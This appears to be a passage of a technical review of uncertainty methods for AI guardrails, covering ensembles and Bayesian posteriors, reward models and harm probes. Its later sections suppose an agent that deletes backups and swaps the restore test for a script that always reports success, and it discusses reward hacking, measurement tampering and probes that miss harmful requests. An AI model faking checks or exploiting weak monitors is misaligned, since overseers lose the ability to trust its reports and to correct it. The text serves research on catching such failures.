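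The last row shows that calibration error alone can mislead. With little data, the radial version had the best calibration error but a very bad log score. Calibration error measures how often the true value falls inside the predicted range, so it treats a near miss and an enormous one the same. The log score grows with the square of the error, measured in predicted standard deviations. An error of 100 standard deviations adds about 5,000, so nine such errors among the 781 test structures would raise the average to about 58. A guardrail with this pattern would look well calibrated even though its rare, confident mistakes could be destructive.

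The ensemble's errors on titanium dioxide were much smaller, so its better log scores there may only reflect accuracy. In a second experiment, on 7,165 small organic molecules, the ensemble was no more accurate overall but still had much better uncertainty estimates. Its typical (root-mean-square) error was 15, against about 13 for both variational versions. But the ensemble predicted an average uncertainty of 12, close to its real error, while the variational versions predicted 6 and 4. The ensemble's log score was also better, at −4.3 against −1.7 and 1.5.

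The variational versions did better than the ensemble when data were scarce. When trained on a fifth of the titanium dioxide data, they had smaller typical errors in predicting the forces on the atoms (1.7 and 1.4 against 2.6), perhaps because the prior discouraged extreme weights. The ensemble, though, made predictions more than 20 times faster. The test structures came from the same collections as the training data, so the study concerns scarce data more than shifted data. Its networks were also small, with only two hidden layers of 15 units.

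### Ensembles that share their weights

The main drawback of ensembles is the computing resources that extra members require, which BatchEnsemble is designed to reduce. All the members share one table of weights for each layer, and each member multiplies the rows and columns by its own small set of factors. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so five separate networks need five million. BatchEnsemble needs the shared million plus 2,000 for each member, or 1.01 million for five members. The company could store the 149 members discussed earlier in the space of about 1.3 separate networks.

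The saving is useful only if the members differ. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do on CIFAR-10 with a standard 18-layer network, using the protocol that Ovadia and colleagues introduced. The table gives results for clean images, the most severely damaged images, and detecting house numbers.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Log score, clean | Accuracy, damaged | Log score, damaged | AUROC, house numbers |
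|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.237 | 55.8% | 2.545 | 0.893 |
| Dropout sampling | 93.6% | 0.210 | 57.8% | 2.054 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.152 | 57.5% | 1.682 | 0.924 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.230 | 54.7% | 2.357 | 0.888 |

BatchEnsemble behaved almost exactly like a single network. In a smaller test with handwritten digits, its members had nearly identical weights and gave nearly identical answers, even on unfamiliar images. A guardrail with 149 such members would therefore in effect sample one hypothesis 149 times.

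On damaged images, giving each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 would score 2.303. The single network scored worse than this, although it was right more than half the time. The deep ensemble scored much better than the single network. It was no more accurate than dropout sampling, so its better score must come from better probabilities.

But better probabilities don't necessarily mean that an ensemble's members disagree usefully about particular images. Suppose a forecaster always took the single network's first choice, gave it a probability of 0.558 and divided the rest equally among the other nine classes. It would score about 1.66, slightly better than the deep ensemble, with the same confidence for every image. Choosing 0.558 requires knowing the network's accuracy on damaged images in advance, which a developer wouldn't know. Still, the calculation shows that an ensemble can get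 most of its improvement under shift by being less confident overall, without identifying which of its answers are wrong.

Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion on tabular and time-series data in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*. To create a shift, they chose two important features and moved the cases with the lowest or highest 2.5 per cent of values from the training data to the test data. On a California dataset, the typical error rose from about 0.10 to 0.18 for both BatchEnsemble and a deep ensemble, but to about 0.54 for a single network and for dropout sampling.

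The members of BatchEnsemble still disagreed less than independent networks. On the shifted California data, the variance between members was 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and 0.386 for the deep ensemble. This time, the method with less disagreement predicted a total variance closer to what the errors implied. A typical error of 0.18 corresponds to a variance of about 0.03, so the deep ensemble's total predicted variance of 0.42 was roughly 13 times too large, and BatchEnsemble's 0.11 was about three times too large. The single network's predicted variance was too small, at 0.04 when its errors implied about 0.29.

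The deep ensemble still had the best log score there, because the score penalises excessive caution less than large, confident errors. On a second dataset, about diabetes, holding back extreme values changed neither the errors nor the disagreement, apparently because it didn't make those cases unfamiliar in any relevant way.

The two studies conflict on BatchEnsemble's overall performance, but both find that its members are less varied. The type of data may explain the conflict. Zamyatin and colleagues also attribute earlier successes with images largely to bigger networks and longer training. For an unfamiliar action like the key replacement, the company needs variety, so separate networks are the safer choice if it can afford them.

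### How much the data should count

Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, make the Laplace approximation practical for larger networks by keeping only a few directions. They look for combinations of weights to which the fit is most sensitive, and allow the weights to vary only along those. In each direction the variance is

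variance = 1/(βλ + 1/σ₀²)

where λ is the sensitivity of the average loss on the training data, σ₀² is the variance of the prior, and β sets how much the data count. The standard Bayesian value of β is proportional to the number of training examples, N, so the variance shrinks as data accumulate. The alternative that they favour leaves out N, so that more data don't shrink it.

Directions were added until the 90 per cent ranges covered at least 90 per cent of held-out data. On strength measurements for 1,030 concrete mixtures, with a network of about a million weights, the alternative reached this target with three directions, while the standard version covered only about 60 per cent of the data with 50 directions. On an artificial curve with 50 training points, the alternative needed two directions and the standard version needed 31. With 1,000 points, the standard version needed 43, and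 its average prediction became visibly worse.

Leaving out N makes the whole dataset count about as much as one average observation. For the company's log of 10,000 actions, the likelihood ratio of 10^574 between the deletion and chance hypotheses would become 10^0.0574, or about 1.14, so the log would be very weak evidence against the idea that harm occurs at random. Edeling and Coveney avoid this problem by applying the scaling only to small changes around a network that already fits the data. But the resulting width is better understood as a setting they tuned to familiar data than as a measure of the amount of evidence. They say the standard scaling isn't defective, since a posterior is supposed to narrow as data accumulate.

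The extra width can also make a model's output worse. A third experiment varied the weights of a network that writes chemical formulas. The original network produced 8,692 valid molecules in 10,000 attempts. With the alternative scaling, the number of valid molecules fell to 6,863 with one direction and 4,435 with three, while the standard scaling left it almost unchanged.

The experiments compare the two scalings with each other, not with an ensemble, and the held-out data for the regression tasks resemble the training data. The science writer Roger Highfield, who has written with Coveney, says in *How Science Works* (2026) that the method doesn't make AI generally trustworthy and that nobody has yet shown that it can detect a chatbot's fabrications. Neither scaling would help with the encryption key, because changing how much the log counts doesn't change the odds between the deletion and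 access hypotheses.

### From uncertainty scores to decisions

None of these studies measures the cost of acting on a forecast of harm, and the scores they use can be a poor guide to it. Suppose that 3 per cent of actions of an unfamiliar type do harm and that, as in the backup example, a harm costs 1,000 units and asking a person costs 20, so the guardrail asks a person about any action with a harm probability above 0.02.

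| Forecast for every such action | Average log score | Decision | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 0.141 | Allow | 30 |
| 0.025 | 0.135 | Ask | 20 |
| 0.05 | 0.140 | Ask | 20 |
| 0.30 | 0.382 | Ask | 20 |

Moving the forecast from 0.015 to 0.025 improves the log score by less than 0.01 but reduces the loss from the decision by a third. Moving it from 0.05 to 0.30 makes the score much worse but doesn't change the decision, though it would matter if the threshold were higher. Large ensembles with and without posteriors mostly differ by about 0.01 or 0.02 in log score, which could reflect either an improvement near the threshold that leads to better decisions or one elsewhere that doesn't.

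Two of the studies include measures that are closer to a guardrail's task. Blørstad and colleagues checked how performance changes when a model answers only the cases with the lowest uncertainty, which is similar to referring the rest to a person. Farris and colleagues measured what share of the most uncertain quarter of predictions was also in the worst quarter for error. Guessing would give 25 per cent. With scarce titanium dioxide data, the ensemble and the independent variational version both reached 55 per cent, and the radial version reached 38 per cent. Both measures favour methods that assign high uncertainty to predictions that are likely to be wrong, but neither gives extra weight to the few errors that would be catastrophic.

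A better test could use existing networks, since Jordahn and colleagues released a large collection of their trained models. Someone could choose a few classes to represent harm, set one penalty for missing them and another for asking a person, and calculate the total penalty for each method's decisions on damaged images. To make the comparison fair, each posterior method should be compared with an ensemble of as many plain networks as could be trained with the compute used to train and tune that method.

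## Comparisons in language models, reward models and harm detectors

The image and molecule networks in those tests were small enough to train from scratch dozens of times. Training a large language model that many times costs far too much, so a developer who wants a guardrail adjusts one pretrained model to make every member of the ensemble. The members then share almost everything. If the pretrained model represents the loss of an encryption key as a routine change of settings, every member starts with the same mistake.

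The usual cheap adjustment is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves each pretrained table of weights W₀ alone and adds the product of two thin tables, which together form an adapter:

W = W₀ + BA

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 8 (the width of the thin tables) has only 65,536. Table B normally starts at zero, so a new adapter doesn't change the model's outputs, whatever its random seed. Ten adapters therefore start as the same function, and only the random values in A and the order of the training examples can make them differ.

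The small number of weights also makes a posterior practical to compute. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Laplace-LoRA, which applies the Laplace approximation to one trained adapter. BLoB (Bayesian LoRA by Backprop) uses variational inference to learn a mean and a standard deviation for every weight in the adapter matrix A. Its successor, ScalaBL, keeps a distribution over only eight numbers per layer when the rank is 8. These methods all treat the pretrained weights as certain, so their posteriors omit uncertainty about what the model learned in pretraining.

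### Adapters on unfamiliar questions

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*. In one test, they trained adapters on 4,957 elementary science questions with four possible answers each, then tested them on biology, computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics questions from MMLU, a broader exam. The ensemble had ten adapters, and BLoB and ScalaBL averaged ten samples. The table gives averages over the five new subjects, and lower is better throughout.

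| Method | Log score, 0.6 billion | Log score, 8 billion | Log score, 14 billion | Calibration error, 8 billion | Calibration error, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 1.72 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.218 | 0.208 |
| Single adapter, temperature scaling | 1.26 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.126 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 1.55 | 1.08 | 0.68 | 0.192 | 0.128 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 1.46 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.114 | 0.144 |
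| BLoB | 1.25 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.149 | 0.171 |
| ScalaBL | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.141 | 0.128 |

The ensemble performs clearly worse in models of up to 8 billion weights. BLoB and ScalaBL had lower calibration errors than the ensemble on all five subjects at all four of the smaller sizes. The smallest ensemble chose the right answer about 42 per cent of the time, but its log score was worse than the 1.39 that comes from giving every answer a probability of 0.25. The ensemble also needed ten training runs where BLoB needed one, though this matters less than it did for image networks because a typical run took only 5 to 20 minutes. Both methods need ten passes through the whole model to make a prediction.

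At 14 billion weights, the ensemble overtakes BLoB and matches ScalaBL. The reason is unclear. If larger networks disagree less with one another, as Kirsch found in experiments with digits, averaging should have helped the largest model least.

Temperature scaling, in the second row, divides a trained model's scores by one number T, which the developer chooses to give the best log score on held-out labelled examples. It uses only one hypothesis and one pass per question, yet it had the best log score in the table at the two larger sizes, which is awkward for both posteriors and ensembles. Most of the posteriors' gain over a single adapter therefore seems to come from lower confidence on all questions. The benchmark has no ensemble with a fitted temperature, which would have been a stronger rival and taken very little extra work.

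Temperature scaling would not fix the company's guardrail. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 3 changes a score of −6 to −2, which raises the harm probability from 0.0025 to 0.12. The guardrail would then send the key replacement to a person, but it would also send every harmless routine action that scored −6. The company also has no data that would lead it to choose 3, because its held-out examples come from the same log, where the network is nearly always right.

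*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of large pretrained models for satellite images, shows that weakness. With moderately heavy cloud added to the images, one model's calibration error was 0.403 with a temperature fitted on clear images and 0.400 without it. A temperature can correct only the overconfidence that a model already shows on familiar data. The 8-billion-weight language model was somewhat overconfident on the elementary science questions, with a calibration error of 0.056, so fitting T helped on the new subjects too.

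Samplawski and colleagues doubt that the MMLU test measures much about unfamiliar inputs, since the answers depend mostly on what the model learned in pretraining. Another of their tests is closer to the key replacement, because the problem stays the same and only its appearance changes. They trained adapters to evaluate logical formulas, then tested them on the same sort of problem drawn as a circuit in text characters. With the smallest model, accuracy fell from about 85 per cent to about 62. The calibration error was 0.126 for a single adapter, 0.135 for the ensemble, 0.128 for ScalaBL and 0.079 for BLoB. These figures varied by up to about 0.03 between runs, so BLoB's lead is suggestive, and the differences among the other three are within the noise.

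The amount of training data mattered more than the choice of method. On Winogrande, a test of which of two people or things a sentence refers to, a single 14-billion-weight adapter trained on 160 examples had a log score of 2.53, far worse than the 0.69 of a coin toss. The ensemble scored 1.72, BLoB 0.71 and temperature scaling 0.58. With 10,234 examples, all four scored between 0.29 and 0.33. The 160-example result for temperature scaling overstates how well it would do in practice, because its validation set held 30,164 labelled sentences, which a company would use for training.

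Disagreement between hypotheses was useful for choosing what to label next. Samplawski and colleagues started with ten labelled examples and repeatedly added the ten on which the sampled models disagreed most. ScalaBL did especially well, the ensemble and a method called TFB were also strong, and BLoB did only about as well as dropout. Samplawski's team developed ScalaBL, which is a reason to want other groups to repeat its results. A company could use the same procedure to decide which of its agent's past actions a person should review.

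In *Robust Langevin Sampling*, Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026) tested a sampler that adds random noise to each training step, so the adapter moves among plausible weights instead of settling on one setting. On familiar science questions, the sampler's log score was 0.264 (lower is better), compared with 0.285 for ScalaBL, 0.293 for temperature scaling and 0.459 for an ensemble of ten. On yes-or-no questions about medical images, it scored 0.254, slightly worse than BLoB's 0.242. They didn't test unfamiliar questions.

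They prove that their sampler converges, but by a measure that can be close to zero even when the samples give separate peaks of the posterior the wrong weights. The deletion and access hypotheses would probably be separate peaks, so the proof would not guarantee the 70 to 30 split on which the guardrail's estimate of 0.30 depends. The proof also does not cover the version they ran on language models, which replaces the analysed step sizes with a standard training algorithm.

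Reported gains over a single adapter need the same scepticism. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) report reductions of up to 84 per cent in calibration error and 76 per cent in log score, using about 1.2 times the training resources of ordinary LoRA. But temperature scaling alone reduced those two measures by 77 and 73 per cent for Samplawski and colleagues' smallest model on one set of science questions.

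### Training against a reward model

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's outputs, usually so that further training can raise the scores. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits the scores r so that

P(people prefer y to y′) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

The developer can then train the language model to write high-scoring answers, or have it write N answers and keep the highest-scoring one (best-of-N).

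Either use creates its own shift in the data. Suppose the reward model slightly overrates long answers. The error hardly matters among the answers that people compared, which were of ordinary length. But once training has rewarded length, the language model writes answers longer than any in the comparisons, where the error may be much larger. More training pushes the outputs further in that direction. The resulting error adds to the bias from picking the highest of many noisy scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the problem for best-of-N as a reward model that is accurate only on typical outputs, and proposes subtracting a penalty that is larger for less typical outputs.

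With several reward models, a developer can combine the scores by averaging them, taking the minimum, or subtracting a multiple of their variance from the average. Suppose five reward models score three answers:

| Answer | Scores | Average | Minimum | Average − 0.2 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Strange, overrated by four models | 9, 9, 9, 9, 1 | 7.4 | 1 | 4.8 |
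| Strange, overrated by all five | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 9.0 |

Averaging reduces independent errors, but four large errors in the same direction still outweigh one correct score. Taking the minimum works like the shortlist rule for harm, because one low score is enough to reject an answer. It also gets stricter as the ensemble grows, even if the new members are no better. With normally distributed errors, the lowest of five scores is typically about 1.2 standard deviations below the average, and the lowest of 20 about 1.9. The variance penalty doesn't get stricter in this way, but it requires choosing a multiplier, and the second answer would still beat the first with any value below about 0.11. None of these methods helps with the third answer.

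A Bayesian reward model can supply the same quantities, with the posterior's variance in place of the spread between members. Being Bayesian does not by itself make the result cautious. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the effective reward from a common probabilistic account of this kind of training, in which the probability that an answer is "optimal" is proportional to e^(r/β). Here β sets how strongly training holds the language model near its starting point. Averaging that probability over the uncertain reward gives an effective reward of

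β × log E[e^(r/β)]

This is never lower than the average reward, because the exponential gives high values more weight than low ones. With β at 2, uncertainty raises the second answer's score to 8.6, from a plain average of 7.4. The formula for expected harm does not have this defect, since it averages the harm itself, but a developer who puts a posterior into an existing training method should check which quantity the method averages.

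### Ensembles against Bayesian reward models

Most early work tested only one of the two methods. Gleave and Irving (2022) studied ensembles of reward models, trained on resampled data, as a way to choose which comparisons people should make. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested whether ensembles could reduce over-optimisation, in which scores keep rising while real quality falls. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement so that they could measure real quality at every stage. Conservative scoring with an ensemble eliminated over-optimisation for best-of-N and improved results by up to 70 per cent in some cases. With reinforcement learning, it eliminated over-optimisation only when combined with a suitable penalty for moving away from the original language model.

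Eisenstein and colleagues were less encouraging the same year, concluding in their paper's title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. According to *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), they found that ensembles work better when the members come from separate pretraining runs with different seeds. This finding directly supports the worry about shared pretraining, but pretraining each member separately takes much more computing. To save computing, *Scalable Ensembling* instead uses one shared network with a separate linear output for each member, and takes the minimum of their scores. Yang and colleagues (2024) took a Bayesian approach to the same problem by applying a Laplace approximation to a reward model's adapter.

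The broadest head-to-head test is *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich. It compares four methods: an ensemble of 20 small networks that take a frozen language model's features as input, a Bayesian linear head (one set of weights on the same features, with a Laplace posterior), an ensemble of eight adapters, and dropout sampling. The researchers trained each on three collections of human preferences, the smallest with about 62,000 comparisons, and tested it on RewardBench, a separate collection that covers chat, safety and reasoning.

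Each method gives every answer a range of rewards. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges of the two answers do not overlap, and the main measure rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones:

score = C/(W + 0.2(1 − W)) − F/((1 − W) + 0.2W)

W is the share of correct predictions, C the share that are confident and correct, and F the share that are confident and wrong. If a model is right in 80 of 100 comparisons, and is confident in 48 of those 80 and in 4 of its 20 mistakes, it scores 0.57 − 0.11 = 0.46.

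The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small networks after training on the smallest collection. The starting model mattered more than the choice between these two methods. The two methods with frozen features did well when the features came from a model that had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. With a general-purpose model, the adapter ensemble and dropout did better because they could change the features. All the methods had calibration errors below 0.1.

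The comparison depends on some choices made by hand. The range extends two standard deviations either side of the reward for the ensemble of small networks, but half a standard deviation for the Bayesian head, and the score counts overlaps between ranges. The Bayesian head's standard deviation is also an odd sort of posterior uncertainty. For an answer with features z it is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

where H adds up the differences between the features of the answers that people compared. To save computing, the researchers leave out a term that depends on the fitted rewards. What remains depends on which answers people compared and not at all on which they preferred, so u measures how unfamiliar an answer's features are.

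By design, *RewardUQ* does not train a language model against any of these reward models. Its test answers are new, but nobody wrote them to exploit the reward model being tested. A fair comparison under optimisation would give an ensemble and a Bayesian reward model the same computing budget, train a language model against each, and compare the real quality of the results. There seems to be no published comparison of this kind using reinforcement learning.

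### Probes for harmful requests

A guardrail can also use a language model's internal activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it processes text. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers, using weights learned in training, and converts that score to a probability in the same way as the company's classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses such probes to catch harmful output as a model writes it, smoothing the probability over successive pieces of text so that one suspicious word does not trigger a block. A probe adds almost no computation, because the model computes the activations anyway.

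Probes can fail badly on new collections of requests. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained probes on three language models, using each of two collections of malicious requests. The probes correctly classified 98.8 to 100 per cent of held-out requests from the same source, but only 0 to 42 per cent of those in HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only malicious requests. One probe that was 99.4 per cent accurate on held-out requests classified none of the HarmBench requests as harmful.

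The opposite error, flagging harmless prompts, is just as common. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a probe on a Llama model blocked 69 of 70 harmless requests about topics that also come up in harmful ones, with its threshold unchanged from the original data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes flagged between 29 and 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The same study found that a probe trained on one model still ranked prompts about as well when applied to later versions of that model, but a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another. A guardrail that compares a probability with 0.02 needs accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking.

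A posterior could help with the missed requests. Bayesian logistic regression puts a prior on the probe's weights and keeps a distribution over them. Suppose that discarding a key produces activity of strength 4 in a direction where the company's 10,000 logged actions never varied. If the prior gives the weight in that direction a standard deviation of 1, the logged actions don't change it, and the score has a standard deviation of at least 4. With the approximation that Sadatsafavi and Riley use, a score of −6 then gives a probability of about 0.10 instead of 0.0025, and the guardrail refers the action. A harmless new kind of action that produced the same activity would get the same increase.

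But a posterior couldn't reduce the false alarms, at least at a low threshold. In this approximation, uncertainty shrinks the score without changing its sign, so estimates below 0.5 rise and estimates above 0.5 fall, but not below 0.5. With a threshold of 0.02, averaging can send more requests to a person but not fewer. The 69 harmless requests would stay blocked unless the probe learned different weights.

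Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so five linear probes trained on the same activations from different random starts end up identical. To build an ensemble, the developer has to create variety some other way, such as by resampling the data or reading different layers. Another option, used in *RewardUQ* for small networks, is to penalise each member's distance from its own random starting point. Weights that the data do not determine then keep their random starting values, so they vary between members much as they would between samples from a posterior.

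*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) varies its probes by training one for each category of harm, then uses the highest of their probabilities. On 100 HarmBench requests and 100 school mathematics problems, this method worked well in the middle layers of a Llama model but missed many more harmful requests in a Qwen model. The mathematics problems are an easy test of false alarms because they hardly resemble harmful requests.

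No published study appears to compare Bayesian probes with ensembles at detecting new kinds of harmful request, so it is unknown whether the probes do better. Guardrail researchers tend to use other methods to improve probabilities. The calibration baselines in *UniGuard* (2026), for example, are temperature scaling and a correction for the model's bias towards answering "safe" or "unsafe" when given empty input.

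A participant in the LessWrong discussion recalled an unpublished attempt from 2021, which is the closest thing to an answer. By this second-hand account, an intern at DeepMind tried Bayesian logistic regression on the activations of one of the company's large language models and found no improvement over ensembling on the tasks considered. Another participant remembered that, at about that time, ensembles of around four capable models did better than Bayesian logistic regression on learned features, and so did prompting the most capable model to state its uncertainty. Neither participant gave figures, and the models are now more than five years old.

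Published results on related tasks are more favorable to Bayesian methods. The Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ*, which is similar to what the intern reportedly tried, beat the ensembles in most settings, although it predicted preferences rather than harm. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) applies Bayesian linear regression to a language model's activations to predict whether its answers are correct, showing that the method is practical at this scale.

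*Beyond Accuracy* comes closest to the missing experiment, but it uses satellite images instead of requests. A Gaussian process, which is a posterior over functions, took a pretrained model's features as input. Under heavy cloud, it roughly halved the overconfidence at about the same accuracy. For one model, an ensemble lowered the calibration error by 0.026 under moderate cloud but raised it by 0.027 under the heaviest. Cloud hides part of the image, so a method that just becomes less confident is bound to look good. A new kind of harmful request can be perfectly clear to a person and still produce activations like those of routine requests. In that case, we have no more reason to expect uncertainty from a posterior over the probe's weights than from an ensemble.

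## Harms that all the hypotheses miss

Neither a posterior nor an ensemble can be used to detect that an action is harmful if every hypothesis or model in it rates the action as safe. The average estimate of harm is then low whatever the weights, and there is no disagreement to indicate a problem.

An experiment with bird photographs shows how easily this can happen to an ensemble. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using only photographs of waterbirds against water and landbirds against land, so a network could fit every label from the background alone. The test photographs included all four combinations of bird and background. On the combination with the lowest accuracy, an ensemble of two networks was right 34.8 per cent of the time, worse than random guessing. Using some labelled test photographs to pick the better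 network raised this only to 36.0 per cent, so both had probably learned much the same thing.

### Open questions and misleading labels

The labels in the bird experiment were all correct, but they didn't settle whether the bird or the background mattered. In other cases the labels are wrong. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar distinction for AI agents. An agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct specification because the wrong goal worked equally well in training, or the specification can be flawed in a way its designers didn't foresee.

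A posterior handles open questions much better than misleading labels. The company's log did not settle whether replacing the encryption key was harmful, so the access hypothesis kept its weight of 0.3 and the estimate was 0.30. Suppose one logged action had made some files unreadable, but nobody had tried to open them and an employee labelled the action harmless. That label has a probability of 0.9975 under the deletion hypothesis and 0.0025 under the access hypothesis. It therefore cuts the odds of the access hypothesis by a factor of 399, and the estimate for the key falls from 0.30 to 0.0036, which is low enough for the guardrail to allow the replacement.

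The company can reduce this effect by allowing for labeling mistakes in the likelihood. If the access hypothesis assumes that employees overlook one in ten quiet losses of this kind, the same label cuts its odds by a factor of only about ten. The estimate is then 0.044, and the guardrail still refers the decision to a person. But a second such label would lower the estimate to 0.007. The company also has to get the rate of mistakes from a source other than the log, because the log doesn't show the harms that employees overlooked.

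### Actual harm and recorded harm

Sometimes the data can't at first distinguish between two hypotheses, and the labels later become misleading. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* describes such a pair. One hypothesis is that the label "harm" appears when harm has occurred, and the other is that it appears when harm is recorded as having occurred. While the recording works, both hypotheses predict exactly the same data, so even correct labels leave the ratio of their weights at its prior value.

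Suppose that the company checks its backups with a nightly test that tries to restore them and logs the result. The agent proposes a clean-up that would delete the backups and replace the test with a script that always reports success. The actual-harm hypothesis gives this a harm probability of 0.9975, and the recorded-harm hypothesis gives 0.0025. The guardrail's estimate depends on how it combines them:

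| Method | Estimated probability of harm | Decision at a threshold of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior, equal priors | 0.50 | Ask a person |
| Posterior, actual harm takes ten more bits to describe | 0.0035 | Allow |
| Shortlist rule with the same ten-bit difference, α = 0.0005 | 0.9975 | Ask a person |
| Ensemble of five, one has learned actual harm | 0.20 | Ask a person |
| Ensemble of five, all have learned recorded harm | 0.0025 | Allow |

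A ten-bit difference is easy to imagine, because the record is a single log entry, while the actual state of the backups depends on disks, file formats and keys. Whether the ensemble catches the harm depends on luck in training. If each of the five networks independently has a one in ten chance of learning to predict actual harm, all five will miss it 59 per cent of the time.

The problem gets worse after the clean-up, because the log then contains a successful restore test, which the recorded-harm hypothesis predicted and the actual-harm hypothesis did not. Even with equal priors, the weight of the actual-harm hypothesis falls from 0.5 to 0.0025. The next time the agent proposes something similar, the estimate is 0.005 and the guardrail allows it. Retraining an ensemble on the new entry would shift its members' estimates in the same direction.

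The shortlist rule offers some protection, because with a small enough α both hypotheses will very probably stay on the shortlist until the recording first fails. If the actual-harm hypothesis counts tampering with the records as a harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. The guarantee no longer holds once an attempt succeeds, because its proof assumes that the true hypothesis generates the data. An α this small also lets in many of the alarming hypotheses that could paralyse the agent.

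### Knowledge that people cannot check

One participant in the forum discussion of Bengio's proposal thought that almost all the interesting work was in finding out whether a hypothesis implies harm. The participant considered this a very general version of the problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which is how to train a model to report the information it has when people can't check the answer.

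In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and feed the camera a false picture. To predict that picture correctly, the AI must somehow represent the tampering. The developers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

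Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those situations. A "direct translator" converts the model's own picture of events into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after seeing the camera footage. Their answers differ only when the footage would fool a person, which never happens in the training examples. If people mislabel any examples, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces their mistakes.

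Having one person tamper with the vault in secret and supply the correct labels is only a partial remedy. It penalises a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That second reporter would fit all the new labels and still miss tampering that relies on something no person understands. Staged attacks on the restore test would similarly teach a guardrail to recognise attacks that the company's engineers can invent.

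Christiano and colleagues also looked for differences between the direct translator and the human simulator that don't depend on labels. Suppose the model gives a plan a 49 per cent chance of tampering with the camera and a 1 per cent chance of really saving the diamond, so the camera will show a diamond about half the time. The direct translator reports those chances. The human simulator starts from the predicted footage. A person would find tampering and a real rescue equally good explanations for seeing a diamond, so the simulator reports about 25 per cent for each. Since either one is enough to explain the footage, it gives only a 0.5 per cent chance to both happening together, compared with about 6 per cent if they were independent. Training could penalise this negative correlation, but a bad reporter could pass the check by adding false correlations in the opposite direction.

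Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe another idea, which is to train reporters by rewarding them for giving different answers when the diamond is safe and when a hacked camera merely shows it as safe. The human simulator gives the same answers in both cases, so this would favour the direct translator. It would also favour any reporter that reacts to some irrelevant difference between the two cases.

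*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the problem into a test for language models. One of its four datasets consists of short programs that may remove a "diamond" from a list. Three printed measurements are meant to show whether the diamond is still there, but the program may fake them. The researchers trained detectors on simple programs with genuine measurements and on harder programs where some measurements were fake, without labelling the fakes. They then measured how well each detector ranked real successes above faked ones.

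Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs, though none matched a classifier trained on the true answers. On stories about an AI with a profit target, a probe trained on the trusted examples did worse than guessing, which means it tended to rank faked profits above real ones. The best technique there looked for internal signs that measurements contradicted one another, which happens when tampering only partly succeeds. On a fourth dataset, about whether programs were correct, no technique closed much of the gap between the simple baselines and a classifier trained on the true answers.

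The company could use this by keeping several independent records of its backups, such as a restore test, file checksums and a weekly check by an employee. A reader of *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a forum post about the work, objected that nobody can build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks we want AI to do. This worry is fair for an AI that runs a research programme or advises a government, but less so for backups, which someone can try to restore.

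### A posterior over notions of harm

Another participant in the forum discussion replied that Bengio's approach might get around the problem. The guardrail would keep a posterior over many notions of harm, including both "harm occurs" and "harm is recorded", and act cautiously with respect to all of them, so it wouldn't have to identify the right one. This requires much less than solving the original problem. With a threshold of 0.02, the guardrail would catch the clean-up as long as the actual-harm hypothesis had a weight of at least about 0.018.

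A third participant answered that choosing such a set of notions seems about as hard as finding the right one. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the set contains every possible rule for sorting actions into harmful and harmless, all with equal weight. Among the rules that fit the log, exactly half classify any given new action as harmful. The estimate is therefore 0.5 for every action not in the log, even though the set contains the right notion, and the guardrail refers all of these actions to a person.

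Shorter lists can have the same problem. Suppose a developer can't tell which of 50 notions is right and gives each a weight of 0.018. If 5 per cent of harmless actions wrongly count as harmful under each notion, and the errors are independent, then 92 per cent of harmless actions will count as harmful under at least one, which is enough to send them to a person. With five notions at that weight, the figure is 23 per cent.

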